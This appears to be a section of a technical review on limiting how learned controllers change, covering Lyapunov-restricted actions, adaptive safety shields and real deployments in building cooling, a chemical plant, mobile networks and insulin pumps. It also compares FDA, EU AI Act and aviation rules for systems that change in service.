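A designer can also keep a limit from being exceeded by removing dangerous choices beforehand. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) give the learner only actions that bring the plant closer to a target set T. They measure the remaining distance with a function L that is positive everywhere outside T. If every available action either enters T or lowers L by at least Δ, the plant reaches T within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is taken at the starting state. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below while the plant was still outside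 T, where L must be positive. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among these actions, so it also covers random exploration.

For the stick, let T be the set of leans up to 0.5, and require each action to reduce any lean above 0.5 by at least 0.1. At a lean of 3, the policy may then choose any action from −1 to −0.7, and the stick reaches T within 25 steps. The range of allowed actions narrows as the lean grows, and at 4.5 only −1 is allowed.

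Random disturbances can make a guaranteed decrease impossible, so a second theorem requires only that L has an upper limit and that each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ. A long enough run of successful steps then brings the plant into T. Each block of steps has a positive chance of containing such a run, so the probability of never reaching T is zero, although there is no longer a fixed deadline for reaching it.

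Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The controller has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. In the safest version, the learner could choose only between two control laws that always add energy. The table shows test trials, which ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| Available control laws | Success in first 10 trials | Average time, first 10 trials | Average time, last 1,000 trials | Longest trial |
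|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only laws that add energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same laws plus constant torques | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing law | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The second row shows that making safe actions available isn't enough. A learner that may also choose a constant torque can repeat it forever, keeping the pendulum in a cycle that never reaches the top. Forbidding actions that remove energy made early performance far better, but final performance was about 12% slower than in the least restricted version. Near each turning point, it is faster to push against the motion and turn the pendulum round quickly, but this briefly removes energy, so the rule forbids it.

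### Limits that loosen as knowledge grows

Part of the cost of prevention comes from uncertainty. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, reduce it with a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe actions and becomes less strict as it learns about the plant. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. At position x and speed v, it can do so if

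x + v²/(2b) ≤ e,

where b is the braking rate it can rely on. The shield permits acceleration only if the train could still stop after accelerating until the next decision. Otherwise it brakes.

Suppose a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. If the maximum braking command is B, the guaranteed braking rate is b = θ_low · B − φ_high, where θ_low is the lowest plausible θ and φ_high is the highest plausible φ. At 20 metres per second, the train needs 500 metres to stop if b is 0.4 m/s². If measurements raise b to 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 metres and can start braking later.

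Every such estimate could be wrong, so each one uses up part of a safety budget ε, the total permitted probability of failure. When the budget runs out, the limits stop loosening but remain in force. The theorem states that the plant stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Its argument has three parts:

- While the estimated limits are correct, every action the shield permits leads to another safe state, and at least one such action always exists.
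- A tighter estimate never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.
- The probabilities that individual estimates are wrong add up to at most ε.

The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that justify faster driving.

Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones and with no shield. No shielded learner crashed in training or testing, so the table reports crashes only for learners without a shield.

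| Task | Average crashes in training | Average crashes in testing | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 111 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 326 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 987 | 25 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The fixed shield reduced the return for both the train and the aircraft. The adaptive shield recovered about half of that loss for the train and nearly all of it for the aircraft. With a fixed shield, the robot could never use what its lamp revealed, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

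All these simulations satisfied the shield's assumptions, including the assumption that unknown constants do not change. If a train's brakes wear out after the shield has raised its estimate of their strength, the estimate becomes unsafe, and this shield has no way to lower it. An adaptive shield also needs a controlled system that permits safe and informative measurements, which Saligrama's worn device did not.

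### Can a policy come to depend on its filter?

If a filter corrects every mistake during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them. Suppose one policy for the stick proposes an action of −0.5, while another proposes +1 and a filter changes it to −0.5. The stick moves identically and both policies earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first policy. Without the filter, the second could topple the stick within four steps. Anisimov and colleagues object to filters because of the same danger in a policy that was once safe, since a filter can hide that the policy has forgotten its safe behaviour.

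One option is to penalize the learner for causing an intervention. Lakhani and colleagues assign the whole episode's error to the gains that caused the handover. The handover happens only after the running total of squared error exceeds the baseline's, and that total can't fall, so those gains always score worse than the baseline. This discourages the learner from choosing similar gains again. A shield that substitutes a good action provides no such signal unless the designer adds a penalty, and a large penalty can keep the policy too far from its limits. Phan and colleagues instead use failures to retrain the policy.

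*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) uses different safety filters in training and operation. During training, a controller that plans ahead with a model sets the range of safe actions, so the policy never tries an action outside it. In operation, a second filter avoids the controller's heavy computation by interpolating between actions already known to be safe. The safety guarantee covers only states near those seen in training. Because the policy still runs with a filter, the design doesn't show that the policy would be safe without one.

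Training without a filter doesn't make a policy safe either. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft task, the learner trained without a filter still crashed an average of 25 times after training. If the filter will stay in place permanently, the policy can depend on it, provided engineers verify the filter as carefully as any other part of the controller. If they plan to remove or loosen it, they first need to test the policy without it in a simulator. Recording how often the filter changes the policy's commands helps in both cases, because the rate can rise as the policy deteriorates, before the plant's behaviour shows a problem.

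## How are limits on change used and regulated in practice?

Engineers have used learned controllers to run cooling plants, a distillation column and mobile networks. The published accounts describe the limits in varying detail, and none includes a proof that the closed loop is stable. Safety has instead depended on restricted actions, a conventional backup controller, and plants slow enough for people to step in.

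### Cooling data centres and large buildings

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff entered them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the system was now controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' constraints, and the local control system checks the chosen action again. If the system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer is designed to avoid a sudden jump.

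The designers deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than they could have, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao don't say how narrow the range was. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it might use predictive control instead. But in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

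Luo and colleagues tested that algorithm on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. They document the limits unusually fully. These are some of the permitted ranges at one site:

| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each chiller | 40–52 °F (4.4–11.1 °C) |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100 °F (4.4–37.8 °C) |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
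| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| Number of chillers running | 0–3 |

The controller could also change each continuous setting by only a limited amount at each five-minute decision. In total, it had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. Software can enforce the action constraints with certainty, but enforcing the measurement constraints depends on predictions. The controller averaged the predictions of ten networks and rejected an action if the average came within one standard deviation of a limit. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed would still break the limit 16% of the time. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks' predictions differ, so it doesn't capture errors that all ten share.

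A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to judge whether to switch a chiller, so the researchers used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers running. They excluded the chillers' starting order from the experiment because it could change only every few weeks.

The system retrained its networks every day on the latest data, without limiting their weights. The researchers instead tested models against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when demand is low. The average error on these tests became their main criterion for deploying a new model.

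The building's conventional rule-based controller took back control if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. A person then had to switch the learned controller back on. Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another and left no permitted action. During the project, the researchers and Trane, the company that managed the buildings' control systems, resolved these conflicts and relaxed other constraints that proved too tight.

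Each experiment lasted three months, with the two controllers running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building, and it met its constraints about as often as the conventional one. This is stronger evidence than the data-centre figure, which is based only on a comparison with past performance.

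One of the improvements shows how much a limit depends on its sensor. The water supplied to the building had to be 45 °F or colder. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so the policy learned to request 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F. This saves energy safely if the supply sensor is correct. If that sensor read 2 °F too low, the water would actually be at 47 °F, over the limit, but the recorded temperatures would still comply.

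### Two valves on a distillation column

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not achieved. ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, and the automation company Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

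The policy first controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits constrained its actions, the existing alarms and automatic safety shutdowns stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. The policy moved the valves in ways the operators had not considered, so they phoned a manager several times to ask whether they should stop it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that the policy works within 5% of the target level, but the companies haven't published the limits on the valves.

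The plant has used the system for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The comparison is also with manual operation, so it doesn't show how much a better conventional controller would have saved.

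This policy doesn't appear to learn while it controls the column. Engineers refined it and installed a new version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The long record is therefore evidence for a policy that people test and replace between periods of operation, but provides little evidence about one that changes its own weights in service.

### Antenna tilt in live networks and in simulation

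Tilting a mobile antenna further down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with other cells, but it can leave distant users without coverage. In *AI: enhancing customer experience in a complex 5G world*, Ericsson describes a trial with the operator MásMóvil in Málaga, Spain. A policy trained on a simulator adjusted the tilt of 127 of 267 cells and kept learning from the results. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, one every four to five days. Download speeds in busy hours rose 12% with similar traffic, and congestion fell almost to zero.

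Ericsson monitored the other 140 cells for comparison but doesn't report how their performance changed, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. It also gives no tilt range, step limit or condition for undoing a change. In a second trial, with Swisscom in Switzerland, an emulator of the network chose new transmission powers for 100 cells before the operator applied them. After two rounds of power and tilt changes, transmission power was 20% lower and download speeds were 5.5% higher.

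Ericsson's research papers describe limits more precisely, but test them only in simulation. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) allows tilt angles from 1° to 16° and at most one step up or down per decision. It defines safety as performing at least as well as an accepted baseline. One version of its safety shield predicts the results of the actions proposed by the policy and the baseline, then carries out the better action. In a simulated network of 21 cells, this version avoided the poor early performance of an unrestricted learner.

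A second version follows the baseline with probability k, which starts near 1 and falls whenever the average reward has held steady or improved. The rest of the time, the policy's actions reach the network unchecked, so a policy with a good average reward could gain more control while still being dangerous in rare states.

Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a new policy on records of a baseline policy's decisions, without experimenting on the network. If the records contain too few examples of an action in a given situation, the new policy must choose that action as often as the baseline does. The required number of examples limits how far the new policy can depart from the baseline. Setting it very high reproduces the baseline, and setting it to zero removes the restriction.

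### Insulin pumps that adapt every few days

Insulin pumps use bounded adaptation on a much larger scale, though without reinforcement learning. The Omnipod 5 uses model predictive control, which plans doses with a model of the patient's glucose. *Closed-loop therapy* cites a one-year analysis of about 70,000 users.

Every five minutes, the pump predicts glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the background supply of insulin. Users replace the pump unit, called a Pod, at least every three days. Each time, the system recalculates the user's "adaptive basal rate" from past insulin use, and it can deliver up to four times this rate, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

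The upper limit therefore moves with the adaptive rate. If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 units per hour, the limit rises from 2.0 to 2.4. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* mentions restrictions on how high the rate can adapt but doesn't specify them. Averaging over several Pods slows any drift, but medical sources disagree about how far back the average goes. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* says six days, while *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports* says that the last 12 to 15 days have the most influence. These descriptions aren't enough to calculate how fast the limit could rise.

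If the pump receives no glucose reading for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode and uses the adaptive rate or the user's programmed rate, whichever is lower. This keeps the pump from using an adaptive rate that has drifted too high, but not one that has drifted too low. Too little insulin is usually the less urgent danger, because too much can quickly cause severe low blood sugar.

In a randomised trial, adults with the Omnipod 5 spent 61% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 44% in the control group. In routine use, *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* found a median improvement of 16 percentage points. The median user spent 2% of the time in limited mode.

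Reinforcement learning for insulin is at a much earlier stage. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial with 16 patients, whose average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the algorithm.

### Smaller steps near a pressure limit

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) applies a step limit to the control of a heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The limit tightens as the system gets closer to unsafe conditions. The learner chooses a setpoint for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. More subcooling can improve efficiency, but it also raises the pressure after the compressor, which must stay below 21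 bar.

The method works as follows:

1. Start at a setpoint known to be safe, here 15 °C, and try 0.5 °C on either side to find the direction in which pressure rises.
2. After each change, wait until the measured subcooling has stayed within 0.5 °C of the setpoint for 120 seconds. Then average the reward over a further 60 seconds.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results, and choose the most uncertain setpoint among those that might still turn out to be best.
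4. If that setpoint lies beyond the range already tried, in the direction of rising pressure, move towards it by a step inversely proportional to a barrier function. This function grows steeply near the limit, so the steps shrink.
5. Stop when the result no longer improves or the pressure comes within 1 bar of the limit.

The second step is an impact window with separate times for settling and measurement. Each trial took about five minutes, including the time to reach the new setpoint.

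| Method, in simulation | Trials | Time | Kept within the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 18 | 1.5 h | yes |
| Most uncertain setpoint first | 22 | 1.83 h | no |
| Random setpoints | 25 | 2.08 h | no |

The new method settled on 23.7 °C, close to the true optimum of 24 °C and below the 25 °C at which pressure would reach its limit. The other two methods could choose any setpoint from 3 to 40 °C and had no information about the limit, so their violations are unsurprising.

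Garg and colleagues then tested the method on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. In both tests, the method came within 2% of the best performance and never exceeded the limit. But the best setpoint on the test bench was 14.4 °C, at least 6.8 °C below the setpoint at which the pressure would reach the limit, so the search for better performance was unlikely to lead the method near the limit. The simulation is therefore the harder test of safety, but it covers only one operating condition.

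The shrinking steps don't guarantee that the next step is safe, because the step formula doesn't bound how much the pressure can rise per degree. SafeOpt and the weight-space method of Cao and colleagues both include such a bound, although it can be wrong. Garg and colleagues also assume that an existing controller stabilises the heat pump at every setpoint, and they leave the stability analysis to future work.

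### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Regulators also have rules for changes. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued its first final guidance on plans for devices that use AI (Ropes & Gray, 2024), then a further version in August 2025.

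FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. In practice, the method covers the data, the retraining procedure and the performance the new version must achieve. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality control, and explains when a change still needs a new submission. Knobbe Martens point out that the guidance isn't legally binding.

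A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates which changes a manufacturer's plan can cover, using the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as the software still detects at least as many real emergencies. It doesn't cover a claim that the software predicts emergencies 15 minutes ahead, because prediction would be a new function.

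Regulators and control engineers count changes differently, as the Omnipod 5 insulin pump shows. The pump can recalculate a patient's basal rate every three days for years without a new application, because the FDA has already cleared the algorithm that does so. Its glucose target could originally be set from 110 to 150 mg/dL in steps of 10. To add a target of 100 mg/dL and modify some alerts, the manufacturer needed a new clearance, which took 176 days according to 510k Database's *K251779 Omnipod 5 algorithm*. The clearance included no predetermined change control plan.

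The evidence also varied with the kind of change. For the new target, the manufacturer relied on a simulated trial, according to a summary by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics. For the adaptive algorithm of the later Omnipod 6, Innolitics lists a randomised study of 132 people. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that an extension to adults with type 2 diabetes required its own submission, even though the algorithm was already on the market for type 1.

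### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment before a provider may sell a high-risk AI system, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

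The Act doesn't require a numerical range, a step limit or a waiting period. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider could therefore define and approve its own permitted changes without an outside reviewer, although authorities can inspect the documentation later. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every plan before the device goes on sale.

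Many learned controllers may fall outside these requirements. For example, a controller that only saves energy, with separate alarms and shutdown systems, might not count as a safety component. For systems that are covered, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs and it learns from them. The provision doesn't mention the stability of a control loop.

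Under the original timetable, the requirements for listed high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Aircraft and learning in service

Aviation authorities are more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance. Neither document offers an established way to approve a flight controller that adjusts its own weights in flight.

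Fixed software can still change an aircraft's gains. Conventional flight controllers look up gains in a table by speed and height, and engineers can analyse the whole table before approval. A policy that selects from a library of approved gains, like Zahed and colleagues' quadrotor policy, could be handled the same way if its training ended before approval. If it kept learning which gains to select, engineers would also have to show that every permitted sequence of selections was safe.

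### Performance tests and stability

The table compares these approaches with a mathematical change rule.

| | Mathematical change rule | FDA plan | EU AI Act | Aviation guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer declares | Baseline, range, step limit, impact window and exceedance rule | Planned changes, how to make and test them, and their impact | Planned changes and measures to keep the system compliant | A model that stays fixed in service |
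| Main evidence | Proof or certificate under stated assumptions | Tests against performance criteria set in advance | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Evidence about the fixed model |
| Change outside the limits | Blocked or reversed | Usually a new submission | New assessment if the change is substantial | New approval |

The legal frameworks cover matters that a stability proof doesn't address, such as the quality of the training data, the instructions for users and whether a device works equally well for different patients. They also apply to image classifiers and other software without a control loop. But passing a performance test doesn't establish a controller's stability margin.

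Suppose a plan for the water tank permits any gain whose average squared deviation from the target, under random inflows, is no larger than at the baseline of k = 0.5. For this loop, the average is proportional to

(1 + sin k) / (2k · cos k).

This expression is 1.69 at the baseline gain of k = 0.5. It falls to about 1.53 near k = 0.74, then rises to 1.68 at k = 0.98. A gain of 0.98 therefore passes the test with a slightly better score than the baseline, but its gain margin is 1.60, about half the baseline's 3.14. A replacement pump twice as strong would make the loop unstable at the new gain but not at the baseline.

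To find the problem, the developer has to test the loop with a stronger pump and a longer delay, or calculate the margin, because more data from the same pump wouldn't reveal it. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act prevents a developer from adding a margin requirement to the plan. A 6 dB requirement, for example, would keep the tank's gain at or below 0.785.
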